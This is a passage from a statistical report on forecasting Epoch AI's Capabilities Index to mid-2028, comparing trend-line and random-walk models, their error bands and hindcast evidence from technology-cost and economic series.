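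Most of the 2.9-point difference between the first two forecasts comes from the amount each adds per quarter. The average change depends only on the first and last values. The first value, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0, is 2.6 points below the fitted line, which makes the average change larger than the line's slope. The twice-differenced forecast repeats the latest change, 4.6 points, in every future quarter.

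The first two central forecasts are close, at 192.1 and 195.0, but the random walk's band is 2.3 times as wide as the line's. An index of 182 in mid-2028 would be surprising under the line but not under the random walk. The two models' one-step errors are nearly equal, at 1.6 and 1.7 points, so the difference in width comes from how the errors accumulate and from the random walk's less precise slope.

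Both bands are probably too narrow even if the models are broadly right. The line's band of ±7.0 assumes that departures from the line do not carry over from one quarter to the next. If half of each departure carried over, the slope would be less certain, the scatter around the fitted line would understate the true variance, and the band would need to be about ±11. Carry-over of that size is hard to rule out with nine values.

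Successive changes in the random walk may also be correlated. Farmer and Lafond extend their formula to a model in which each change contains a share θ of the previous shock. A θ of about 0.15 best fits the eight ECI changes and widens the band from ±16.3 to about ±18. Farmer and Lafond warn that this version of the formula is inaccurate for small m.

The lower end of the twice-differenced band is 131, which is impossible because the frontier has already reached 162.5 and cannot fall. The band also assumes that the second changes are independent, but they tend to reverse, which may be a sign of over-differencing. Modeling the reversals with the estimated moving-average coefficient of about −0.3 narrows the band to roughly ±50, which is still too wide to be useful.

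This model's central forecast is also fragile, because it multiplies the latest change by eight. The forecast drops from 199.3 to 193.9 if Epoch AI's September edition is used for every value instead of only the last, and to 188.5 if the mid-2026 edition is used for every value. Across the same three versions of the data, the trend-line forecast ranges only from 191.0 to 192.7, and the random-walk forecast from 192.6 to 195.0.

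None of these figures includes uncertainty about d. If d were 1.25, with one-step shocks of 1.7 points, accumulated shocks alone would produce a band of about ±18, wider than the random walk's band with its slope error included. The local Whittle estimate of d for the nine quarters is 1.38, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.3, so the data do not rule out a value of 1.25.

### Dates for an index of 180

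Forecasts of AI progress often give the date of a milestone instead of a value at a fixed date. To turn an error band into a range of dates, the forecaster finds when its upper edge, centre and lower edge each reach the threshold. The results for a threshold index of 180 are as follows.

| Model | Upper edge reaches 180 | Centre reaches 180 | Lower edge reaches 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | Late April 2027 | Early September 2027 | Mid-February 2028 |
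| Random walk with drift | Mid-February 2027 | Late July 2027 | Mid-August 2028 |

The first date is when the index has a 2.5% chance of being at 180 or above under the model, and the last is when that chance reaches 97.5%. A series that cannot fall stays at 180 or above once it reaches 180. A random walk with normal shocks can fall back below 180, so its dates for reaching 180 are slightly too late.

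The line's range spans nearly ten months and the random walk's spans eighteen. The random walk's central date is about six weeks earlier, but its latest date is six months later. Someone who must be ready by the earliest plausible date would plan for February 2027 under the random walk and April 2027 under the line.

Both ranges extend further after the central date than before it. For the random walk, the early side is 5.4 months long and the late side 12.6. This is partly because the band widens with time, so it is already wide when its lower edge reaches the threshold. It is also because the waiting time is the remaining distance divided by the growth rate. From 162.5, the index has 17.5 points to go, which takes 4.3 quarters at 4.06 points a quarter. Growing one point a quarter faster shortens the wait by 2.6 months, while growing one point slower lengthens it by 4.2.

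In extreme cases, the range of forecast dates has no latest date. Under the twice-differenced model, the upper edge of the error band passes 180 before the end of 2026, but the lower edge never reaches it because the uncertainty grows faster than the index. The same happens with a random walk if its estimated drift is small compared with the standard error. A published range that has a latest date therefore depends partly on assuming that the growth rate is stable.

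### The scores of September and November 2026

Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, which provides a first check on forecasts from mid-2026. The linear trend predicted 166.1 ± 4.6 for the end of that quarter, and the random walk predicted 166.6 ± 4.3. The score is close to both predictions and only about 1.2 times as probable under the random walk as under the linear trend, so it gives little reason to favor either model.

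One quarter is too short a horizon to tell the models apart. Their central forecasts differ by half a point, and their bands are almost equally wide because only one new shock has occurred. The twice-differenced model's forecast of 167.1 was the closest of the three, but this isn't evidence that the model is useful two years out, when its band is ±69.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a later, more informative score in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November. Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, above what the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. Zvi adds in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches this score, so a lucky measurement of a single model is a less likely explanation.

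For the end of 2026, the line predicted 169.8 ± 4.9 and the random walk predicted 170.6 ± 6.4. A score of 174 is inside both bands, though near the top of the line's band, and seven weeks of the quarter remained. That score is about 2.2 times as probable under the random walk as under the line. This is weak evidence for lasting shocks, but a steeper trend line starting in mid-2026 would explain the score just as well.

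The scores may also not be fully comparable. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch AI estimates the index. If the score of 174 comes from the new method and the scores for the nine quarters come from the old one, some of the gap may be due to that change.

If the year-end score is 174, refitting the line to eleven quarters raises its mid-2028 forecast from 192.1 to 195.0. The random walk's forecast rises more, from 195.0 to 200.4, because it starts from the new record and has a higher average change. The gap between the two forecasts almost doubles after half a year.

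### Forecasting when the tests are undecided

The simplest response is to pretest, which means running a unit-root test and using whichever model it favours. With only nine quarters of data, the choice of test determines the model. Neither the Dickey-Fuller test nor KPSS rejects its null at 5%, so an analyst who runs only Dickey-Fuller uses the random walk and reports ±16.3, while one who runs only KPSS uses the line and reports ±7.0. Both analysts treat a failure to reject the null as evidence for it, and neither band allows for the chance that the test led to the wrong model.

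A forecaster can average over the two models by giving each a weight and combining their full distributions. With equal weights on the line and the random walk, the 95% band for mid-2028 runs from about 181.5 to 208. This is wider than the average of the two models' bands because the tails come almost entirely from the random walk. Given the nine quarters of data, the random walk is about 1.5 times as probable as the line. Weighting the random walk at 60% and the line at 40% to reflect this moves the limits only slightly, to about 181 and 209.

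Models with low weights can still have a large effect on the tails. If the twice-differenced model gets 10% and the others 45% each, the band widens to between 174 and 221. An analyst who averages models should therefore think hardest about the weight of the model with the widest band. The data offer little help with this choice, because nine quarters are too few to show much about whether the growth rate itself wanders.

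A prior on d extends this approach to the orders in between. The forecaster assigns a probability to each possible d before looking at the data, then updates it according to how well that d explains the data. Because the error grows at an increasing rate as d rises, averaging over several values of d gives a wider band than using their average. Equal weights on 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 give an eight-quarter error of 2.8 one-step shocks, the same as for a random walk, while their average, 0.875, would give 2.3.

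Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, developed a full method of this kind for economic series. It predicts the average growth rate over a long future period. Multiplying that average by h and adding the latest value converts it into a forecast of the level. The forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Summarize past growth by its average and twelve weighted averages. The weights follow cosine waves that complete between half a cycle and six cycles over the sample, so faster movements, which may mislead about the long run, drop out.
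2. For each possible order of the growth rate, treat these averages and the future average as jointly normal. This gives a Student t distribution for future growth.
3. Give all orders between −0.4 and 1.0 equal weight in advance, adjust the weights to the data and combine the distributions.
4. Widen the result until it has at least the stated coverage for every order in the range, and for two further forms of slow movement in the growth rate.

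The fourth step is there because a prior guarantees coverage only on average. Müller and Watson calculate that, for the least favourable order, a 90% interval from the third step would contain the outcome only 81% of the time.

In their forecast of average US inflation over the 25 years from 2014, the 90% interval runs from 1.4% to 5.7% a year, assuming short memory. Allowing for uncertainty about the order widens it to between −1.8% and 6.5%, and the final widening takes it to between −2.6% and 6.8%. Diebold (2014), in *Discussion of Mueller and Watson*, says the method's two main advances are removing the effects of misspecified short-run behaviour and including uncertainty about the long-run parameters.

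Müller and Watson's method is closely related to the simpler formula for a random walk with drift. If growth has short memory, converting their interval to the level gives the same variance factor, h + h²/m, but with the size of the shocks estimated only from slow movements. Higher orders of the growth rate add to this uncertainty.

Two obstacles prevent the method from being useful for the ECI. The first is its range for the growth rate's order of integration, −0.4 to 1.0. The level's order is one higher, so the range corresponds to d between 0.6 and 2 for the index. This suits analysts who doubt that shocks fade completely, but it excludes a trend-stationary index (d = 0), one of the two main candidates here.

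The other obstacle is that the ECI has only eight changes, too few to compute twelve cosine averages. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) uses about one average for every six observations, which would mean only one for the ECI. The Student t distribution would then have one degree of freedom, and a 95% band would need a multiplier of 12.7, compared with 2.36 for the random walk above.

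Lunsford and West tested such methods on 136 annual economic series, covering ten variables in up to 18 countries over roughly 150 years. At each date, they used only earlier data to construct a nominal 68% interval for the average over the following decades, then checked how often the actual average fell inside it. The table gives the median coverage for some of their models.

| Model of the variable | Stationary, 10 years | Stationary, 25 years | Non-stationary, 10 years | Non-stationary, 25 years |
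|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant average, independent shocks | 50% | 42% | 13% | 9% |
| Carry-over estimated from the data | 70% | 66% | 55% | 40% |
| Average over orders from −0.4 to 1 | 73% | 67% | 56% | 39% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 70% | 72% |

Averaging over orders worked well for variables that appeared stationary, such as output growth, but its intervals were too narrow for interest rates and other persistent variables. A random walk was close to correct for the persistent variables. For those that appeared stationary, its ten-year intervals were typically 6.6 times as wide as the constant-average model's and contained the outcome far too often. No model was reliable at 50 years.

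The second row includes a simple pretest, because Lunsford and West switch to a random walk whenever the estimated carry-over reaches one. It performed about as well as averaging. But these results come from samples of at least 48 years, and all the methods rely on the data to correct a poor starting assumption. With two years of data, the width of the band depends largely on the prior or the choice of test.

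Forecasters of AI trends can still average the models' forecasts if they report the weights. For the ECI in mid-2028, the most informative report would give the error bands from the trend line and the random walk, along with the combined band and its weights, so that readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own.

### What the bands leave out

All the bands above assume that the process of the past two years continues. If growth sped up by the same ratio as in 2024, when it rose from about 8 to 15 points a year, the frontier would go from 162.5 in mid-2026 to about 219 by mid-2028, above the bands of both the line and the random walk. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning improve by 6 points a year. If the frontier slowed to that rate from 174 at the end of 2026, it would reach 183 in mid-2028, below the line's band.

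The worked series had one break in three and a quarter years. If breaks kept arriving at that rate, the chance of at least one over two years would be 46%, though the rate is estimated from a single break. Müller and Watson acknowledge that large enough breaks after the sample can make any forecasting method fail. In their simulations with breaks like those in postwar US data, their widened 90% intervals contained the outcome between 79% and 95% of the time.

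The bands also come from models with a straight trend, although several accelerating curves predicted well in Epoch AI's April 2026 study. A forecaster who considers such curves plausible would have to include models with those curves in the average.

The error bands also omit revisions to the index. GPT-5.2 Pro scores between 152 and 153 in one Epoch AI table and 155.1 in the September 2026 edition. A revision of 2 or 3 points is larger than a typical quarterly shock. Scores are uncertain even within one edition, and the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. A forecast of capability, rather than of the published score, therefore needs an error band around its starting value. This would widen the one-quarter forecast band considerably and the eight-quarter band very little.

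Finally, the index may reach the limit of what its benchmarks can measure. In the ECI formula, a model that scores close to 100% on every benchmark could have almost any capability above the difficulty of the hardest one. Researchers can measure an index of 195 or 200 only if they keep producing harder benchmarks, and the scores will depend on how those benchmarks link to the old ones. Progress itself could also slow as it approaches a limit, and none of the three models represents such a slowdown.

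Most of these risks have no agreed probability, so adding them to a formula would require guesses. Past forecast errors offer a partial substitute. Farmer and Lafond do not model structural breaks, but the errors they measured across many technologies include the effects of breaks that occurred.

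## Which model has forecast technology better

When statistical tests cannot distinguish a trend line from a random walk with drift, the other evidence is how well each model has forecast. AI capability scores are too recent to provide much of a record, but data on technology costs go back decades. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond used such data to test the random walk with drift.

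### Hindcasts of 53 technology costs

A hindcast is a forecast that uses only the data available at some past date, so the analyst can compare it with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond collected annual unit costs for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They class 39 of these as chemicals and only four as hardware (laser diodes and the three technologies in the table).

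| Technology | Annual values | Average yearly change in log cost | Standard deviation of yearly changes | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | −0.45 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | 0.32 | −0.15 |

The logarithms are natural, so −0.50 means the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year. θ is the share of the previous year's shock that carries into the current year's change. With independent shocks, the ten-year forecast for transistors would be a 150-fold fall in cost, with a 95% band extending a factor of about 6 either way. For DRAM, whose yearly changes vary more, the factor would be about 16 (own calculations).

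For each technology and each possible starting year, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last five changes in log cost. They extended the latest cost at that average rate and recorded the errors up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. To pool technologies and horizons, they put all the errors on one scale by dividing each one by the technology's estimated volatility and by the growth factor in their variance formula.

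The pooled errors are far from independent, because forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data and cover nearly the same future years. Farmer and Lafond therefore judged significance by simulation. They generated many artificial copies of the dataset from their model, repeated all the hindcasts on each, and checked whether the real errors fell within the range of the simulated ones.

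A random walk with independent shocks failed this test, predicting squared errors about half as large as the real ones. A model with correlated increments, in which one faster-than-usual fall in cost tends to follow another, fit the errors better. With θ = 0.63 for every technology, it matched them well from three to 20 years ahead and predicted slightly too little error at one and two years. But the individual estimates of θ averaged only 0.25, and that value did not reproduce the distribution of the errors. Farmer and Lafond leave open whether the model is well specified.

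At horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, although few series are long enough to show this. Estimating the trend from more than five changes in cost made the forecasts more accurate, by about as much as one would expect if each technology's growth rate never changed. Forecasters of technology costs therefore have reason to use all the available data. ECI forecasters have less reason to do so, because the growth rate in their data changed in 2024.

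### Evidence on whether shocks last

Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk for its forecasting performance rather than on the basis of a unit-root test. They considered most of their series much too short for such tests and cited Blough's argument about near-identical processes. They reported that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than a regression on time, especially at short horizons. For the comparison, they pointed to a 2013 study by Béla Nagy and colleagues, which applied trend-stationary models to a similar dataset. This is weaker evidence than running both models on the same data and estimation windows.

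The size of the errors provides a further check. The next table gives the squared error expected from the five-change method, in units of the average estimated variance of yearly changes, if costs followed various processes (own calculations). The figures leave out the extra error from estimating a variance from only five changes, which would double the values for independent shocks.

| True process | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
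|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line, no carry-over | 1.0 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Trend line, 90% carry-over a year | 1.2 | 9.4 | 85 |
| Random walk with drift, independent shocks | 1.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Random walk with drift, θ = 0.63 | 1.4 | 20 | 209 |
| Long memory in the changes, H = 0.7 | 1.3 | 17 | 206 |

The real errors were close to the fourth row, so shocks to technology costs do not vanish within a year or two. If they did, the errors at 20 years would have been less than a tenth as large. The hindcasts are much weaker evidence on whether shocks fade slowly, because a series that keeps 90% of each departure from its trend from one year to the next produces nearly the same errors as a random walk with independent shocks. Positive correlation between the shocks in such a series could make its errors larger still.

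Farmer and Lafond expected to find long memory because they regard it as a natural result of changing conditions. Under long memory, forecast errors grow faster with the horizon than under an ordinary random walk. The observed growth in errors matched their model with short-lived correlation, so they did not investigate long memory further.

The last two rows of the table suggest that this conclusion was premature. Long memory with a Hurst exponent of 0.7 in the changes, or d = 1.2 in the level, gives errors within about a sixth of those from the θ = 0.63 model at all three horizons. The errors are similar because the window contains only five changes. At 20 years, most of the error comes from a badly estimated slope, which hides differences in how shocks accumulate. Longer windows would distinguish the models better, but fewer series are long enough to provide them.

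The number of forecasts also overstates the evidence at long horizons. Only nine technologies have enough data for a 20-year hindcast, and together they provide 11 non-overlapping forecast periods, three of them for US milk (own calculation). Across all horizons up to 20 years, milk accounts for a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that their results were qualitatively unchanged when they weighted every technology equally or removed a random half of the technologies.

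### From unit costs to capability scores

These results favour forecasting from the latest value if AI capability behaves like the cost of a product. The two kinds of data differ in units, in how they summarize a period and in how researchers selected them.

A unit cost has a natural scale, because halving it means the same thing at any level. But Farmer and Lafond call the search for constant units a ubiquitous problem, since a television set made in one decade differs from one made in the next. The problem is more serious for ECI, because its points are arbitrary and Epoch AI revises old scores, which has no close equivalent in a record of past prices.

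The standard deviation of yearly changes divided by their average has no units, so it allows a rough comparison across technologies. The ratio is 0.48 for transistors, 0.55 for hard disks and 0.84 for DRAM. For the ECI frontier since mid-2024, it is 0.21 after converting quarterly figures to yearly ones, lower than for any of the 53 technologies. If the true ratio matched that of transistors, the random walk's 95% band for mid-2028 would be ±37 points instead of ±16 (own calculations). Extending the sample back to 2023 raises the ECI ratio to 0.40, so much of the apparent regularity comes from starting the sample after the pace changed.

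Many of the cost figures are yearly averages, whereas the worked series uses end-of-quarter values. Averaging a random walk makes its successive changes correlated, an effect Holbrook Working analysed in 1960. For a continuously changing cost, the correlation is 0.25, which corresponds to θ = 0.27. Averaging alone could therefore explain the θ of 0.25 that Farmer and Lafond found across individual technologies, but not the 0.63 that matched their forecast errors. Neither value necessarily applies to ECI. Using 0.63 would widen the mid-2028 band to about ±21, though the formula is only approximate for so few changes.

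Selection is harder to correct for. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose improvement was not significant over the full sample, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out. The pooled errors come from technologies that kept improving, so they understate the risk that progress stops. The database is similarly biased because researchers built it from whatever records they could find, and successful products are more likely to leave long records. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it ends before the oil shock of 1973.

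For AI, the inference is strongest for hardware costs, which the dataset includes, and weaker for training compute and capability scores. It supports treating surprises as lasting at least several years, but it does not establish how wide the error bands for ECI should be.

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of this group's work on time-series models of technological performance. Besides cost over time, it covers experience curves, which relate cost to cumulative production, and diffusion curves, which describe how a technology spreads. The earlier paper reported that, in the 2013 study, forecasts based on date had performed about as well as those based on cumulative production.

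Diffusion curves allow for the slowdown that a random walk with constant drift leaves out. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) present a method of known accuracy for forecasting technologies that follow an S-curve. They predict with 90% probability that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, with a median of about 85. The upper limit is 16 times the lower one, even though they assume the general shape of the curve. The method is better suited to measures of AI use than to ECI, since diffusion describes how widely people use a technology, not how capable it is.

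### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The closest equivalent for AI capability is Epoch AI's acceleration study of April 2026. It used an expanding window, in which the training set grows by one observation before each new round of forecasts. The first training sets ended in January 2024 for METR's time horizon, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for the WeirdML index.

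Epoch AI recorded each curve's typical error in predicting the next data point and all points within three, six, nine and 12 months. It chose six months as its main horizon before comparing the curves. It then checked the ranking by repeating the comparison with one observation left out at a time, or a tenth of the daily data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials was counted among the best.

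The candidates were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with up to one bend, and five smooth curves. Epoch AI constrained the smooth curves so that growth could speed up but not slow down. All eight are fixed functions of time (one also depends on the model's type), so the published list does not include a random walk with drift.

Adding one would test whether the gap between the latest score and the fitted curve helps to predict the next scores. The random walk also estimates growth differently, from the first and last values alone, so the cleanest comparison would keep the slope the same in both forecasts. More generally, the forecaster could use

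forecast = value on the curve + w × latest gap from the curve.

Setting w = 0 gives Epoch AI's method, and setting w = 1 carries the whole gap forward. The value of w that predicts best at each horizon estimates how much of a shock remains after that time. This estimate is more useful to a forecaster than knowing only whether the series has a unit root.

The table shows a small version of the comparison for the worked series. It gives the root mean square error of forecasts two quarters ahead, using an expanding window (own calculations).

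| Data start | Number of forecasts | Straight line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 7 | 7.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 2024 Q2 | 4 | 3.7 points | 2.7 points |

With the longer series, the random walk was more accurate than the straight line in all seven forecasts. However, the straight line could not follow the change of pace in 2024, while the random walk started each forecast from the latest score. Its success is therefore consistent with either lasting shocks or a single break. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning models would be a stronger competitor to the random walk.

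Starting in mid-2024 removes most of that problem, and the random walk was still more accurate in three of the four comparisons. But the first of these forecasts uses only four values, and with so few the two methods differ little. Even if the frontier followed a stable line with independent errors, the random walk's expected squared error for that forecast would be only 14% higher than the other method's. Four overlapping forecasts cannot reveal such a small disadvantage, so the result is weak evidence for lasting shocks.

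### Long-horizon forecasts of economic series

Economic data provide longer records. Lunsford and West (*Journal of Econometrics*, 2026) compared six forecasting models and found that, for variables that appeared non-stationary, the random walk's 68% intervals had roughly the right coverage at horizons of 10 and 25 years.

This result does not apply directly to a rising AI index, because the variables were interest rates, real exchange rates and the ratio of investment to output, which have no steady upward trend. For variables that rise steadily, such as output per person, Lunsford and West forecast the growth rate. If the growth rate follows a random walk, the level has d = 2, as in the twice-differenced model whose band for the ECI in mid-2028 was ±69 points.

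The simplest model tested assumes that growth has a constant average and independent shocks, which makes the level a random walk with drift. Its intervals were too narrow for the stationary variables as a group, but it did about as well as the better models for output growth, productivity growth and share returns, which each have little correlation from year to year. So a random walk with drift gives ten-year error bands of about the right width if growth stays around a constant average, and bands that are too narrow if that average wanders. Eight quarterly changes in ECI are too few to tell which case applies.

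Wide intervals can have good coverage without being useful, so Lunsford and West also calculated a score that adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing. The penalty is 6.25 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside a 68% interval. At ten years, the random walk had the best score in 48% of cases for the non-stationary variables, more than any other model. For the stationary ones, its typical score was about three times as bad as that of the constant-average model. Wrongly assuming a unit root therefore makes interval forecasts much worse at long horizons.

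Coverage also varied widely between series. For 25-year forecasts of non-stationary variables, the random walk's coverage rate ranged from 39% to 84% across the middle half of the series. Some of this spread is chance, because each series of about 150 years allowed at most four non-overlapping 25-year forecasts.

Lunsford and West included random walks but no model with a fixed time trend to compare them with, which is the opposite of the gap in Epoch AI's study.

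### Whether pretesting improves forecasts

In *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, Diebold and Kilian (1999) compared the two models by simulation. They generated series with a linear trend and a carry-over (ρ) of 0.5, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 or 1, in samples of 25 to 1,000 observations, and forecast up to 100 periods ahead. They tested three strategies. The first always differenced the data and used a random walk with drift. The second always fitted a trend and estimated the carry-over. The third ran a Dickey-Fuller test at 5% and differenced unless the test rejected a unit root. They ran 20,000 trials for each combination and compared the mean squared errors.

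Pretesting for a unit root did at least as well as routine differencing for almost all sample sizes and horizons. When the carry-over was high, the test seldom rejected a unit root, so the two strategies usually gave the same forecasts. When it was 0.5, the test usually rejected a unit root, so the forecaster avoided unnecessary differencing. That mistake doubled the squared error with large samples and distant horizons.

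The comparison with the trend model was less one-sided. Differencing often gave better forecasts in small samples even when the series had no unit root, because the estimated carry-over is biased downwards and occasionally exceeds one, which makes the forecast explode. Diebold and Kilian describe differencing as insurance against these problems. It improved forecasts for short, persistent series but worsened them for long series or those that returned quickly to trend. So a test that misses a slow return to trend can still lead to the better forecast.

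For quarterly data with 80 to 200 observations, they recommend pretesting when the carry-over is at least 0.97. At 0.9, always using the trend model was better than pretesting, and at 0.5 the two methods were equally good. They acknowledge that this advice depends on the carry-over, which the forecaster does not know, but argue that estimates for most economic series are high enough to favour pretesting. In Malla and Hu's experiment, where many series were stationary, following the tests also beat differencing every series.

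This evidence is of limited use for the ECI. The smallest sample in the simulations had 25 observations, and the ECI series since mid-2024 has nine. A Dickey-Fuller test almost never rejects a unit root in such a short series, so pretesting at 5% almost always leads to differencing. Diebold and Kilian suggest that a level other than 5% might give better forecasts. Their simulations also contain no structural breaks, whose effect they leave for later work.

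Their trend model also differs from common practice in AI forecasting, which is to fit a curve and read off its value at a future date. Their model estimates how much of a departure from trend carries over to the next period, and its forecast starts from the latest value and moves gradually back to the trend line. If departures from trend fade slowly, fixed curves like Epoch AI's will do worse than this model, particularly over the next few quarters. Their defence of trend models therefore does not extend to fixed curves.

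### Independent forecast errors in the AI series

An expanding window can produce many forecast errors from a short record, but one unexpected result can affect most of them. A model that is 5 points above trend changes the error of every six-month forecast made in the half-year before its release. The number of non-overlapping periods is a better measure of how much evidence there is. The table counts the periods that fit between the end of each first training set and the publication of Epoch AI's study (own calculation).

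| Measure | Six-month periods | 12-month periods |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 3 | 1 |
| METR time horizon | 4 | 2 |
| Mathematics index | 3 | 1 |
| WeirdML index | 2 | 1 |

These are upper limits on the number of independent errors. If shocks last, errors in successive periods can still be correlated, because a forecaster who keeps using the old trend line misses in the same direction each time.

The 12 six-month periods also provide less evidence than 12 independent tests would, because the four measures cover many of the same AI models over the same months. One unexpectedly strong release can affect all four measures. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8 across measures, four measures would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

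Four periods are too few to show which of two forecasting models is better, even if one wins every time. If the models were evenly matched and the periods independent, a model picked in advance would have a 6% chance of winning all four periods and a 3% chance of winning five out of five. The ECI record since June 2024 will cover five six-month periods by the end of 2026. For forecasts two years ahead, where the trend line and the random walk differ more, it will not cover five separate periods until mid-2034.
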